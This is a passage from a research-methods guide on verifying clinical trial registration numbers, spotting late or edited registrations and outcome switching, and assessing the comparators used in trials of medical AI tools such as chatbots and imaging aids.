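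NICE (2023) sent the topic back to its committee after the first retraction, and NICE (2024) withdrew guidance on the procedure because a journal had retracted the main evidence for it. In April 2025, NICE published replacement guidance that restricts the procedure to formal research studies. Hospitals already using it may continue, and NICE encourages them to collect data.

CooperSurgical objected that more than 45 unretracted studies supported the device and that it had sold over 155,000 units since 2018. NICE replied that high-quality evidence of benefit was lacking, but it found no major safety concerns. The retractions removed much of the reason to believe the device helps, but they are not evidence that it does harm or doesn't work. A systematic review, *Management of impacted fetal head at cesarean birth*, found equivocal results for the babies.

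The same journal was equally slow with an osteoporosis trial by another team. Mark Bolland, Grey's colleague, pointed out in March 2021 that the reported bone densities were 0.21 to 0.24 g/cm², whereas the scanner's maker gave a normal range of 0.96 ± 0.12. If 0.12 is the standard deviation, the patients were at least six standard deviations below normal. The journal assured Bolland three times that the data were correct. It retracted the paper in December 2023, after its integrity team obtained the raw data and found highly similar sequences of values in the two arms. Readers of the published paper could have noticed the implausible densities but not the similar sequences, because means and standard deviations don't preserve the order of the patients.

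## Looking up the trial registration number

Recalculating a paper's statistics only checks whether its figures are consistent with each other. The registration number leads to a separate record of the trial's plan. A reader can check whether that record describes the same trial and whether the researchers created it on time.

### What the rules require

The best-known rule comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of general medical journals whose recommendations many others follow. According to ICMJE's *L. Clinical Trials*, editors should consider a trial for publication only if the researchers registered it publicly by the time the first patient consented. Some publishers repeat this rule in their own policies. Under BMJ's *Trial registration* policy, for example, BMJ journals reject any trial begun since July 2005 if the researchers registered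 it after recruitment started.

Researchers can register a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov or any primary registry in the World Health Organization's network, and they must fill in 24 standard fields. Under the WHO (2009) criteria, a primary registry must have procedures to confirm that the trial and the person registering it exist. It must also keep a public record of changes and never remove a trial. If it closes, its records move to another registry. A genuine number from a primary registry should therefore not disappear.

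The ICMJE's definition of a trial includes devices and changes in the process of care, so it covers AI that reads scans and chatbots that treat depression. It less clearly covers experiments in which researchers randomise doctors to diagnose written cases with or without AI, because a trial has to measure a health outcome in patients or participants. Those researchers may reasonably have thought they did not need to register.

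A journal may support the rule without enforcing it. Pscheidl and colleagues studied COVID-19 trials and found 118 in journals that follow the ICMJE. For 36 of these (31%), the researchers had registered late, had not registered at all, or had given dates too unclear to show whether they registered on time.

### Recognising the number

The prefix usually identifies the registry. In the table, "n" stands for a digit.

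| Registry | Format | Example or pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ClinicalTrials.gov (US, international) | NCT and eight digits | NCT04838756 |
| ISRCTN (UK, international) | ISRCTN and eight digits | ISRCTN75566721 |
| Chinese Clinical Trial Registry | ChiCTR and ten digits, starting with the year; older numbers contain extra letters | ChiCTR2200057863 |
| Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry | ACTRN and 14 digits | ACTRN12626000389303 |
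| UMIN (Japan) | UMIN and nine digits | UMIN000022487 |
| EU Clinical Trials Register | Year, six digits, two digits | 2020-nnnnnn-nn |
| Clinical Trials Registry – India | CTRI, year, month, six digits | CTRI/2024/05/nnnnnn |
| Pan-African Clinical Trials Registry | PACTR, year, month, more digits | PACTR202405nnnnnnnnn |

The number can also show roughly when the researchers registered the trial. ChiCTR2200057863, for example, dates from 2022. ClinicalTrials.gov issues its numbers more or less in sequence, and those starting with NCT02 mostly date from the mid-2010s. Such a number would be odd for a trial of a GPT-4 chatbot, unless the researchers had added the chatbot to a long-running study.

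### Where to search, and in what order

The original registry is the first place to look, because it has the full record and usually the history of changes. CONSORT 2025 asks authors for a link, but it is safer to also search the registry for the printed number, in case the two don't match.

If that fails, the reader can try WHO's search portal, which collects copies of records from registries around the world. This helps when the reader doesn't recognise a number's format or the registry's website is offline. WHO's *International Clinical Trials Registry Platform (ICTRP)* page explains that nobody can register a trial on the portal itself. The portal's copies can be out of date. According to BioMed Central's *The WHO International Clinical Trials Registry Platform* (2020), ISRCTN sends its updates once a week, so a trial missing from the portal may just be new.

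The portal can also lead to a second record for the same trial, since researchers sometimes register in more than one place. Of the 176 registered trials that Pscheidl and colleagues examined, 60 had two or more records, and for 45 of these, the trial's paper left out at least one record. A second record can change whether a trial counts as registered late, as it did for three trials that had an earlier entry in the EU register.

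The third step is to search without the number, using the title, the investigators' names, the condition and the intervention. Scott, Rucklidge and Mulder (2015) did this for psychiatry trials in *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials*. They searched ClinicalTrials.gov, ISRCTN and the registry of the first or corresponding author's country. They counted a record as a match only if its description fitted the trial and the person responsible for the registration was an author of the paper.

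An AI product's name may change between registration and publication, so searching for the developer's name and a plain description such as "polyp detection" may also help. Even so, a search will often find nothing. 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* describes a 2026 analysis that linked only 34 of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States to registered prospective trials. An empty search does need explaining, however, if someone has published a randomised trial of the device.

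The last step is to write to the authors, who may not answer. Pscheidl and colleagues contacted 44 research teams, allowed 14 days, sent a reminder and waited another seven. Eleven teams (25%) replied. Pscheidl and colleagues treat silence as a reason to trust a trial less, but seven of the 11 teams that replied had registered prospectively. Such teams were probably more likely to reply, but some of the silent teams may also have registered prospectively. Peer reviewers are more likely to get an answer, because authors who want their paper published have to respond to the editor.

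It helps to note the date of every search, because a record that won't open today may open next week.

### No number in the paper

Leaving out the registration number used to be common. Van de Wetering, Scholten and colleagues (2012), in *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications*, looked at 302 reports of randomised trials from November 2010 and found a number in only 166 (55%). They wrote to the teams behind the other 136 and got 51 replies. Nineteen of those teams had registered their trial but left the number out of the paper, and 32 had never registered.

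Missing registration numbers are rarer now and probably a worse sign. Of the 188 COVID-19 trials, 17 did not report one. Pscheidl and colleagues found four of these registrations by searching and a fifth by writing to the authors, but only one of the five was prospective. They counted the other 12 trials as unregistered.

Before concluding that a registration number is missing, a reader should check the whole paper, the supplement, the protocol and other papers on the same trial. The number may be printed outside the abstract, or the journal may have added it later. One *Corrigendum* (2021) only adds a missing ClinicalTrials.gov number to an abstract. Van de Wetering and colleagues found 60 registered trials with more than one publication, and for 24 of them the researchers gave the number in only some of the papers or in none.

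Nobody seems to have measured how often reports of AI trials leave out the registration number. He, Yang and colleagues found a registration number in 1,863 of 28,248 publications on AI in clinical settings, but many of those publications don't report trials, so most of them had no number to include.

### A number that matches no record

The most likely cause is a typing error. Wickwar, McBain and colleagues (2016), in *Erratum to*, their protocol for a trial of botulinum toxin, replaced NCT102577224 with NCT02577224. The first number has nine digits, one too many for ClinicalTrials.gov, and anyone who counted them could have guessed the correction. (The erratum also misspells the registry's name, as "Clinicaltrials.ogv".)

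The nearest AI example is a literature review rather than a trial. In *Correction*, Yan, Rahgozar and colleagues (2022) fixed the registration details in their protocol for the review, which uses language-processing software. One identifier they had printed began with 0.176. It looks like a DOI, a permanent identifier for online documents, missing the 1 from its opening "10".

The review was registered with the Open Science Framework, a general research website outside WHO's network. Registering a trial only there gives researchers a dated plan, which is much better than nothing, but it doesn't meet the ICMJE's rule.

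Searching for some registration numbers finds nothing because the registry has received the record but not yet posted it. The authors should then have a confirmation from the registry that they can forward. If they can provide neither a working number nor a confirmation, a reviewer should treat the trial as unregistered. A claim that the registry deleted the record is a weak explanation, because WHO has a rule against removing trials.

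### A record that the reader can't open

Sometimes a record exists but outsiders can't read it. Pscheidl and colleagues found one such trial, and Scott and colleagues found two among 181, both in registries that were not freely available. The registry's website may also be down, in which case the WHO portal may have a copy.

Another innocent cause is that ClinicalTrials.gov can keep the record of a device trial out of public view until the device is approved, in what the ICMJE calls a "lock box". This matters particularly for AI because regulators treat much medical AI software as a device. Sims, Sanchez and colleagues (2016), in *Shoulder Arthroplasty Trials Are Infrequently Registered*, found a shoulder replacement trial whose number led to a withdrawn record, with the explanation that the device did not yet have US approval or clearance.

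Researchers can opt out of the lock box, and the ICMJE considers a registration inadequate if they don't. A hidden record may still be genuine and have the right date, so a peer reviewer can ask the authors for a copy that shows the submission date.

### A record that belongs to another study

A single wrong digit can turn one valid number into another, so even when a number leads to a record, the reader has to compare that record with the paper. The journal notice *Incorrect Trial Registration Identifier* (2022) corrects the ClinicalTrials.gov number of a trial of medication reviews in hospital to NCT02999412. The format of the wrong number would not necessarily have alerted a reader to the error.

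The quickest details to compare are the investigators, the institution, the country, the condition and the intervention. If all of these match and only the outcomes or the sample size differ, the record probably belongs to the trial and the researchers may have changed their plans, which is a separate problem. If the investigators and the institution don't match, the reader should consider three ordinary explanations:

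- The paper is a secondary analysis. The ICMJE tells researchers not to register these separately but to cite the number of the original trial.
- The trial produced several papers. Sims and colleagues found NCT00408096 in two papers with different titles and first authors, which may or may not have been reports of one trial.
- The team confused two of its own trials. *Getting our house in order*, an audit of trials connected with two research centres in Oxford, describes what were apparently two similar trials at different sites whose identification numbers had got mixed up. Another registry entry linked to the results of a different trial with a similar design.

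#### The tai chi trial

None of these explanations settled the best-documented recent case, a digital health trial that did not test an AI tool. Chen, Liu and colleagues published the randomised trial in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) in 2025 and gave its registration number as ChiCTR2200057863. It tested whether tai chi with wearable devices improved cognitive function in older adults with type 2 diabetes. The JMIR Editorial Office (2025) retracted the paper on 4 December 2025.

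The registration number was real, but the record belonged to people at the Shanghai University of Sport, where none of the paper's authors worked. The ethics approval number was IRB-AF37-V1.0 in the paper but 102772022RT029 in the record. The registered protocol also differed substantially from the published study in its sample size, inclusion criteria and outcomes. When the journal contacted the university, staff replied that the registration had nothing to do with the paper.

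The corresponding author sent the journal the form for approval IRB-AF37-V1.0 and said the study had begun as a collaboration between the university and the authors' institution. According to this account, the people named in the registration were not authors because they had only obtained it and had taken no part in the study. The corresponding author added that the authors' institution had reviewed the ethics again and issued a second approval. The authors argued that a formal amendment had been unnecessary because the core aims concerning diabetes had not changed.

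The editors rejected this explanation because the authors could not supply the Shanghai approval listed in the record and had not adequately justified the changes to the protocol. The authors also gave no evidence to justify leaving the university's staff out of the study and the acknowledgements. The university continued to deny any connection, which undercut the claim of a collaboration. All the authors agreed to the retraction.

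The editors did not accuse the researchers of inventing data, and the trial may well have taken place. But because it had no registration of its own, readers could not tell which outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance. Although the denial of a connection required a letter, a few minutes spent reading the record would have revealed the different institution, ethics number and protocol. Checking only that the number existed would have missed these differences.

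In an earlier digital health case, the journal *Trials* retracted the published protocol for WELL.ME, a trial of personalised mobile therapy for people with cardiovascular disease. According to the retraction notice (Compare, Kouloulias and colleagues, 2018, *Retraction Note*), the investigation began with inconsistencies between the protocol and its registry entry. No journal appears to have retracted an AI trial because of its registration number, although retraction notices are hard to search by cause.

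### An ethics or grant number in place of a registration

Authors sometimes give an ethics approval or grant number as the trial registration number, but readers can usually tell from the format. *Cervical spine motion during tracheal intubation with videolaryngoscopy versus Macintosh laryngoscopy*, a 2026 report of a trial outside AI, gives both a registration number and an ethics approval number. The registration number is ACTRN12626000389303. The ethics approval, from a hospital committee, is "Decision n° 4665/QĐ-BM", a format that no public registry uses.

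Two other identifiers can also be mistaken for trial registration numbers. A number starting with CRD usually comes from PROSPERO, which registers systematic reviews. A number starting with U1111 is a Universal Trial Number, which WHO issues to help link records of the same trial in different registries. Researchers can obtain one without registering the trial.

The mistake is often innocent. A submission form may have a single box for "approval or registration number", or an author may believe that ethics approval counts as registration. The ICMJE states that it doesn't, because an ethics committee's files are not a public record of the planned outcomes. The reviewer can ask whether the trial also has a registry number. If it has none, it is unregistered. The ethics number is still worth keeping, since many registry records include one and it can help confirm or rule out a match, as in the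 tai chi case.

### Genuine but late registrations

To check whether a trial was registered prospectively, the reader compares the registration date with the date the first participant joined. The ICMJE takes the registration date to be the day researchers first submitted the record to the registry. The record may appear publicly days or weeks later, and a reader who uses that later date will wrongly call some trials late. Of the 109 COVID-19 trials that Pscheidl and colleagues judged prospective, 25 met the standard only when judged by their submission date. They report that ClinicalTrials.gov is the only registry that publishes this date. If a trial in another registry looks a few days late, the authors' confirmation email may settle the question.

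Of the 188 trials, 109 (58%) were registered prospectively, 39 were registered late, 12 had no registration that could be found, and 28 had missing or conflicting information. Researchers prospectively registered 83% of the trials with at least 200 participants, but only 25% of those with fewer than 100.

The pandemic may have been unusual, because researchers were in a hurry and registries were busy. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers 362 trials published from 2017 to 2021 in gastroenterology and liver journals, a field where many AI trials test endoscopy tools. Researchers had registered 312 of the trials, 249 of them prospectively (69% of all 362). Late registration is so common that it is weak evidence of a research team's dishonesty.

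The length of the delay matters more. In the COVID-19 sample, researchers registered 16 of the 39 late trials within 30 days of starting, 12 after 30 days but before the trial ended, and 11 after it ended. Scott and colleagues found longer delays in psychiatry, where 30 of 61 late registrations came at least a year after the trial started.

A trial may be registered slightly late because the team followed a different rule. Columbia University's *FinalRule NIH ICMJE Summary Table* shows that US regulations allow registration up to 21 days after the first participant enrols, so a team can comply with them and still break the ICMJE's rule. The American therapy chatbot trial registered five days after the researchers sent out invitations would fall within the 21 days.

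How much late registration weakens a trial depends on what results the researchers could have seen before registering. If the primary outcome is a depression score after eight weeks, there are no results to see in the first two weeks. But if it is the number of polyps found during a colonoscopy, results arrive from the first day, and a month's delay could let the researchers see much of the data before they name their outcome. Registration after the trial has ended gives no assurance that the outcomes were chosen before the data were seen.

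Readers can check a trial more easily when its authors disclose that they registered it late. The intubation trial's researchers state in their report that they registered it retrospectively, in March 2026, and give August 2023 as the date of ethics approval. The ICMJE also expects late registrants to explain the delay in the paper. Systematic reviewers disagree about whether late registration alone should exclude a trial.

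### Start dates that change after registration

Researchers can edit a registry record, including the start date, at any time, so a late registration can come to look prospective. Suppose researchers register a trial on 20 May and give 1 April as the start date. A year later they change the start date to 1 June. In the current record, the trial now seems to have begun 12 days after registration.

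Holst and Carlisle (2024), in *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*, measured how often this happens. They used a program to compare successive versions of the records for 11,908 trials that were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov in 2015 and completed or stopped within five years. In 235 trials (2.0%), the original start date was before registration but the later one was not. These trials made up 3.9% of those that looked prospectively registered after five years.

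In 158 of the 235 trials (67%), the researchers changed the start date after the trial had finished, by which time they should have known when it began. Holst and Carlisle found publications for 113 of the 235. None of these papers mentioned the change, and in 12 the researchers said they had registered the trial prospectively.

This pattern suggests that some researchers changed the date to satisfy a journal or regulator, but it can't show that any particular team did. Start dates moved in both directions, and some trials that had looked prospective counted as late after the change. Some researchers may have entered a planned date and later replaced it with the true one. Others may have taken the start date to mean the day their funding began. Holst and Carlisle also counted a trial as late if the researchers registered it even one day after it started, so some of the 235 needed only a tiny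 correction to become prospective.

To check one trial, the reader opens the record's history on ClinicalTrials.gov and selects the first version. Comparing the start date there with the date of first submission shows whether the trial was originally registered late. The reader then looks through the later versions to find when the researchers changed the start date. Trials often start later than planned, so an edit before recruitment began is routine, but one made after the trial ended needs an explanation, particularly if the original record already listed the trial as recruiting.

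The paper may help show which date is right. If the researchers write that they recruited from April, the original start date was probably correct and the registration was late. Holst and Carlisle found that only 6% of the papers on the 235 trials gave the original date, compared with 61% in a comparison group, so the paper will more often give the edited date or neither date. A peer reviewer can then ask when the first participant signed a consent form, a date every trial team should have on file.

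## Comparing the registry record with the paper

Once readers know that a registry record belongs to the trial, they can compare its plan with the published paper, mainly to look for outcome switching and selective reporting. Outcome switching means adding, dropping, promoting or demoting a primary outcome, or changing its time point. Selective reporting means leaving out results because of what they show.

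### Choosing the version of the record

Researchers can edit a registry record at any time, so the version to compare with the paper is the last one they submitted before the first participant joined. If they registered in March, edited the record in April, began recruiting on 1 May and edited the record again in September, the April version shows the plan as it stood before recruitment. If they registered after recruitment began, the first version is the best available.

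On ClinicalTrials.gov, the Record History tab lists every version by date. According to DataLookout's *How to Get Alerted When a ClinicalTrials.gov Record Changes* (2026), the list names only the sections that changed, so a year's delay looks the same as a corrected typo. Selecting two versions and clicking Compare shows deletions in red and additions in green. The German Clinical Trials Register also has an accessible history. Where a registry's history is hard to use, a dated protocol is the best substitute.

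Comparing the paper with only the latest version of the registry record can miss a changed outcome, because the researchers may have edited the record to match. In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) compared the registry histories of 292 randomised trials, chosen at random from 1,746 at German university medical centres, with their papers. In 41 (14%), the latest version matched the paper, but the researchers had changed the primary outcome in the record after the trial began. In 13 of these 41, they had added, dropped, promoted or demoted an outcome.

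The gap was wider in *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19*, which covers 122 drug trials. It counts 87 changes to primary outcomes between the first and last versions of the records, but only nine between the last version and the paper. (These may be counts of changes rather than trials, since the same table has 153 changes to secondary outcomes.)

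The latest version of the record also doesn't show whether a trial recruited as many participants as planned, because researchers replace the planned number on ClinicalTrials.gov with the actual number when the trial ends.

### What to compare

| Part of the plan | Difference to look for | What it can do to the result | Possible innocent reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary outcome | Another measure, cut-off or time point | Makes a false positive more likely | The record was vague and the paper adds detail |
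| Arms | An arm is missing from the paper | Hides an unfavourable comparison | The researchers reported that arm elsewhere |
| Comparator | A waiting list instead of another tool | Makes the AI look more effective | The other tool went off the market |
| Sample size | Many more or fewer participants than planned | Exaggerates the effect, if the researchers stopped when results looked good | Recruitment was slow or money ran out |
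| Eligibility | New limits on patients or input data | Removes cases that the AI handles badly | Someone entered the wrong limit in the registry |
| Dates | Shorter follow-up than planned | Misses a benefit that fades or a harm that comes late | The funder set a deadline |

**Primary outcome.** Many registered outcomes are too vague to compare properly with those in the paper. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) had people assess 538 outcomes registered prospectively for 75 trials. Only 69 (13%) were completely defined, with the measurement, any cut-off and the form of analysis. A paper that names a questionnaire where the record lists only "depression" may therefore follow the original plan exactly. If the protocol predates the data, it may show which questionnaire was planned.

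A vague outcome also raises the risk of a false positive. Suppose researchers testing a chatbot measured depression with two questionnaires at 4, 8 and 12 weeks, giving them six possible primary outcomes. If the chatbot has no effect, each outcome has a 5% chance of producing a p value below 0.05. If the six were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The chance of at least one that favours the chatbot would be 1 − 0.975⁶, or 14%, compared with 2.5% for a single outcome named in advance. Because scores from the same people are correlated, the actual chance is below 14% but still above 2.5%.

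Holst and colleagues classify a new time point or measuring method as a minor change. But in this example, all the extra false positives come from choosing among time points and questionnaires.

**Arms and comparator.** One trial tested a therapy chatbot against both questionnaires and ChatGPT. If the researchers had left out the ChatGPT arm, readers would have seen only the favourable comparison with questionnaires. Testing two versions of a tool and publishing only the better result exaggerates the tool's benefit, because the better result is partly luck. If researchers change the comparator partway through a trial, early and late participants in the control arm receive different care.

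**Sample size.** Stopping early can bias a result if the researchers stopped because of what they saw. If they test the data at five equally spaced points and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, a tool with no effect has about a 14% chance of a "significant" result. Even when a tool works, stopping when the measured effect is high tends to exaggerate it. Planned interim analyses avoid the extra false positives by using stricter thresholds, so it is worth checking the protocol for a stopping rule. Stopping because recruitment was slow mostly makes the result less precise.

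A trial can have several mismatches at once. *Pericapsular nerve group block for total hip arthroplasty*, a 2026 systematic review unrelated to AI, excluded one trial in which the registered sample size, the size calculated in the paper and the number randomised all differed. The trial's secondary outcomes also differed from the registered ones.

**Eligibility.** In the trial that compared a therapy app with a workbook, the discrepancy in the entry thresholds affects who the result applies to, but it probably didn't favour either arm. In a trial of an AI that reads scans, a minimum image quality added after the trial began would be more worrying, because it could exclude the scans that the AI read badly.

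### What counts as an adequate explanation

According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, researchers may need to change their plans in response to new evidence or unforeseen problems, and each version of the protocol should record what changed, when and why. An adequate explanation in the paper covers the same points, states whether anyone had seen results by arm before the decision to change the plan, and gives the result for the original outcome.

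*Effects of Adding a Structured Exercise Programme to Ergonomics Training*, a 2026 trial outside AI, gives an unusually full account of how it differs from its registration. The researchers registered four primary outcomes for the trial, which studied women dairy farmers. After collecting the data, they made a different measure, the Numerical Rating Scale, the only primary outcome. They call this choice post hoc and give the date they amended the registry. They also explain that the registered age limit of 50 was a clerical error, since the approved protocol allowed women up to 60, and they repeated the analysis without the eight participants over 50.

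This declaration lets readers judge the trial, but it doesn't give the protection that choosing the outcome in advance would have given. The result on the new primary outcome is exploratory, and readers should give at least as much weight to the four registered outcomes.

Some researchers argue that a change is acceptable if they made it before anyone saw the results. *COMPare*, an analysis of researchers' responses to criticism of 58 misreported trials, includes this argument from the team behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of blood pressure drugs. They wrote that they had registered all their outcomes before "data lock and unblinding", meaning before they closed the dataset and learned who had received which treatment. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of picking a favourable outcome, but CONSORT still requires researchers to declare any change made after the trial began, so that readers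 can judge it for themselves. The defence is also weaker in an unblinded chatbot trial, where researchers may know roughly how each arm is doing long before data lock.

Holst and colleagues found a changed primary outcome in 161 of the 292 trials they examined, but the trial researchers mentioned the change in only two of the papers. In one, they said they would report some primary outcomes in another paper. In the other, they called the new outcome a "more sensitive and direct measurement", which explains the change but doesn't show when they made it.

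### When the AI changes during the trial

In AI trials, the paper may also differ from the registry record for a legitimate reason, because developers update their software. Liu and colleagues ask authors to explain what changed between versions and why and, where possible, to give a regulatory identifier that changes with each new version of the device.

Updates are hard to avoid with commercial language models. Half of the 74 reports that Ko and colleagues reviewed concerned off-the-shelf products, which companies may update without publishing a list of changes. A product may also have several parts, such as a language model and a system that retrieves documents for it, and a change to any of them can alter the answers. Switching from the chatbot's website to a programming interface can also alter the answers, because the website may add hidden instructions or tools such as web search.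 Ko and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the version, dates of use and method of access.

Registry records have no dedicated field for the model version, so its absence is not suspicious. But the recruitment dates may reveal an undeclared change of model. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so a trial that began treating patients in January 2024 can't have used it throughout.

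An update doesn't necessarily make the comparison unfair, provided that the researchers kept randomising to both arms, but it can make the overall result hard to interpret. Take an invented trial with 200 people in each arm:

| Period | Recovered with AI | Recovered without AI | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version | 54 of 120 (45%) | 48 of 120 (40%) | 5 points |
| New version | 48 of 80 (60%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 20 points |
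| Whole trial | 102 of 200 (51%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 11 points |

The overall difference of 11 points is an average across two versions of the tool, and a clinic that buys it now will get only the new one. But the new version's benefit may not be 20 points, because the gap of 15 points between the two periods could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

If an AI tool is updated during a trial, researchers should report the date, how many people in each arm joined before and after it, what changed and why, and who made the decision. They should keep everyone in the main analysis and show the two periods separately. Dropping the people who used the old version while keeping all the controls would break the randomised comparison. The reason for the update matters because researchers can't control whether a supplier withdraws a model, but if they rewrite the chatbot's instructions after disappointing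 early results, the data has influenced the intervention.

Ideally, the protocol specifies one version of the AI tool or sets a rule for updating it. If the plan changes, researchers should also amend the registry record promptly. CU Anschutz's *Audit History of your Record…Only a Click Away* (2021), a university's advice to its researchers, recommends doing so within 30 days.

### How often AI trials' registry results and papers disagree

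In the main study of disagreement between registry records and papers on AI trials, He, Yang and colleagues compared the results reported in each, rather than checking the paper against the registered plan. They searched ClinicalTrials.gov and the EU Clinical Trials Register for AI trials registered by the end of 2023 and found 3,710, slightly more than half of them observational. Of the 3,710, 1,106 were complete and only 101 had results in a registry. Twenty-six trials had results in both a registry and a journal, which gave 28 pairs of trial and paper to compare.

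None of the 28 pairs agreed completely. The table shows how often they differed, and how often missing data prevented a comparison.

| What the researchers compared | Differed | Missing data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enrolment or arms | 9 (32.1%) | 0 |
| Number of primary outcomes | 6 (21.4%) | 0 |
| Description of the primary outcome | 4 (14.3%) | 0 |
| Size of the effect on the primary outcome | 6 (21.4%) | 9 (32.1%) |
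| Direction of that effect | 2 (7.1%) | 9 (32.1%) |
| Number of secondary outcomes | 19 (67.9%) | 0 |
| Share of secondary outcomes with a positive result | 0 | 26 (92.9%) |
| Number of adverse events | 16 (57.1%) | 0 |
| Rate of adverse events | 5 (17.9%) | 21 (75.0%) |

The study's headline figure for selective reporting, 53.6%, applies separately to secondary outcomes and adverse events. Fifteen papers had fewer secondary outcomes than the registry, and 15 had fewer adverse events. Only two papers had fewer primary outcomes than the registry, and four had more.

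He et al. count any outcome that is in the registry but not in the paper as selectively reported, whatever the reason. Some authors may have hidden a bad result, but others may have run out of space or saved the outcome for a second paper. Adverse events may also be missing for an ordinary reason, because papers often cover only those that the researchers attribute to the intervention, while ClinicalTrials.gov requires researchers to post adverse events regardless of cause.

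The sample is small, so the 53.6% has a confidence interval from about 36% to 70%. The sample is also highly selected, since its 26 trials are only 2.4% of those completed. He and colleagues call the underestimation of adverse event rates "alarming", but they could compare those rates in only seven pairs, and the rates differed in five.

Nobody seems to have compared the plans at enrolment with the papers across a large set of AI trials. In their 2026 review, Ko and colleagues consulted registry records to fill gaps in the papers, but did not report how often the records and papers differed.

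### Disagreement in other fields

Studies outside AI have compared registered plans with papers more directly. Cristea, Naudet and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, took a random sample of trials published in 2024, of which 69 were prospectively registered. In 24 of these (35%), the primary outcome in the paper differed from the registered one in what it covered, or in how or when the researchers measured it. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites an earlier systematic review of 27 such studies, which found a similar median of 31%.

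Holst and colleagues found a higher rate, 41%, even though they compared each paper with only the latest version of its record. That figure includes small changes in detail, and the rate for major changes alone was 18%. Before discussion, their assessors reached only moderate agreement on whether a paper departed from its record (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). One reason was that 48 of the 292 papers never explicitly named a primary outcome. A reader who is unsure whether an outcome changed should therefore ask the authors.

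Reported inconsistency rates are much higher for blinding. *Discordant Information on Blinding in Trial Registries and Published Research* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared what registries and papers said about who was unaware of the treatment allocation. It found at least one inconsistency in 1,080 of 1,340 trials (80.6%), most of them funded by industry, and in 70 of 98 trials (71.4%) in a separate random sample. But its criteria count missing detail as well as contradictions. A trial counts as inconsistent if the paper names the blinded groups and the registry names only some of them, or even if neither source has any information.

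A real contradiction about blinding still matters, for example if the plan was for someone who didn't know participants' group assignments to rate their symptoms, but the paper shows that the rater knew the assignments.

A mismatch doesn't always favour the researchers. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* describes a 2013 study by Hannink and colleagues, who found outcome discrepancies in 75 of 152 surgical trials. The discrepancies favoured statistically significant results in only 21 of the 75 (28%). After finding a switched outcome, a reader should look for the result on the original one. If the paper reports it and it points in the same direction as the result on the new outcome, the switch probably made little difference to the conclusion. A peer reviewer can ask the authors to add a missing result.

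## Establishing what the control group received

A trial can follow its registered plan exactly and still be hard to interpret, because its result is a difference between two groups and the paper may describe only one of them properly. Suppose people who use a chatbot for eight weeks improve by 6 points on a depression questionnaire. The chatbot added 5 points if the control group improved by 1, but only 1 point if the control group improved by 5. The 6-point improvement alone is weak evidence that the chatbot helped, because people tend to join trials when they feel particularly bad, and many would have improved anyway.

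### What each comparator can show

AI trials mostly use one of six comparators.

| Comparator | Question the trial answers | Main caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting list (controls get the tool after the trial) | Is getting the tool now better than waiting for it? | Attention and hope may explain the benefit |
| Usual care | Does the tool improve on what these clinics already do? | Care differs between clinics and may be poor at the trial's sites |
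| Unaided clinicians | Do clinicians do better with the AI than with no help? | Another kind of help might work as well |
| Clinicians with ordinary references | Does the AI add anything to search engines and textbooks? | One arm may get more training or time |
| Sham or simpler chatbot | Does one particular feature of the tool matter? | Both versions may be useless, or both useful |
| Another AI model | Which of two AI tools works better? | Neither may be better than no AI |

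A waiting list can distort a result in either direction. People who know that help is coming may put off looking for it elsewhere, which makes the tool look better than it is. Others may get impatient and find a therapist or another app, which hides some of the tool's benefit.

Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) used a simpler chatbot as the control in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, a two-week trial by the company Woebot Health. To isolate the effect of adding generative AI, they randomised 160 adults to a version of the company's app that used it or to one that followed fixed rules. Participants were about equally satisfied with the two versions. In the generative arm, 66% identified their version correctly, but only 34% did in the other arm. If everyone made a guess, about two-thirds of each arm thought they had the generative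 version, so participants seem to have been unable to tell the two apart. Expectations about generative AI therefore probably affected both arms equally, which could not have happened if the control group had been on a waiting list. But the trial can't show whether either version is better than nothing.

Readers can't tell from success rates how demanding a comparator was. Of the early AI trials that Han and colleagues reviewed, the main result was favourable in 48 of 58 (83%) that compared clinicians with and without AI, 16 of 20 (80%) that compared AI with routine care, and six of eight (75%) that compared AI directly with clinicians. In three of those last six, the researchers set out only to show that the AI was not much worse than the clinicians.

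The comparator also tends to depend on the kind of AI. Researchers tested 50 of the 59 medical imaging systems as an aid to clinicians, but compared 12 of the 14 systems that used structured data, such as health records, with routine care. Any difference in effect size between the two kinds of AI would therefore partly reflect the different comparators.

### How much the choice of control changes the result

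The clearest evidence comes from trials with two control arms, because random assignment puts similar people in each. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, for example, the therapy chatbot outperformed questionnaires alone by 2.67 points on a depression scale from 0 to 27, but ChatGPT by only 0.19 points.

Birk, Kochhar and colleagues (2026) describe a similar finding in their *JMIR Mental Health* editorial, *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited*. Researchers compared purpose-built digital treatments with libraries of popular content that people find when looking for help online, and the results differed by less than 0.15 standard deviations. Birk and colleagues argue that a good comparator should match the tool in structure, attention and credibility, so that any remaining difference is due to the ingredient under test.

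Reviews that compare separate trials give less consistent results. *Mobile phone-based interventions for mental health* (Goldberg, Lam and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 meta-analyses covering 145 randomised trials and 47,940 participants. Smartphone interventions beat inactive controls, such as waiting lists, by 0.32 to 0.47 standard deviations on psychological symptoms and quality of life. Effects tended to shrink as the controls became more demanding. For example, text messages to help people stop smoking had an effect of 0.31 against controls that included nothing intended as treatment, and 0.19 against active controls. Goldberg and colleagues also had to exclude 36 meta-analyses because each had pooled different kinds of control into one average.

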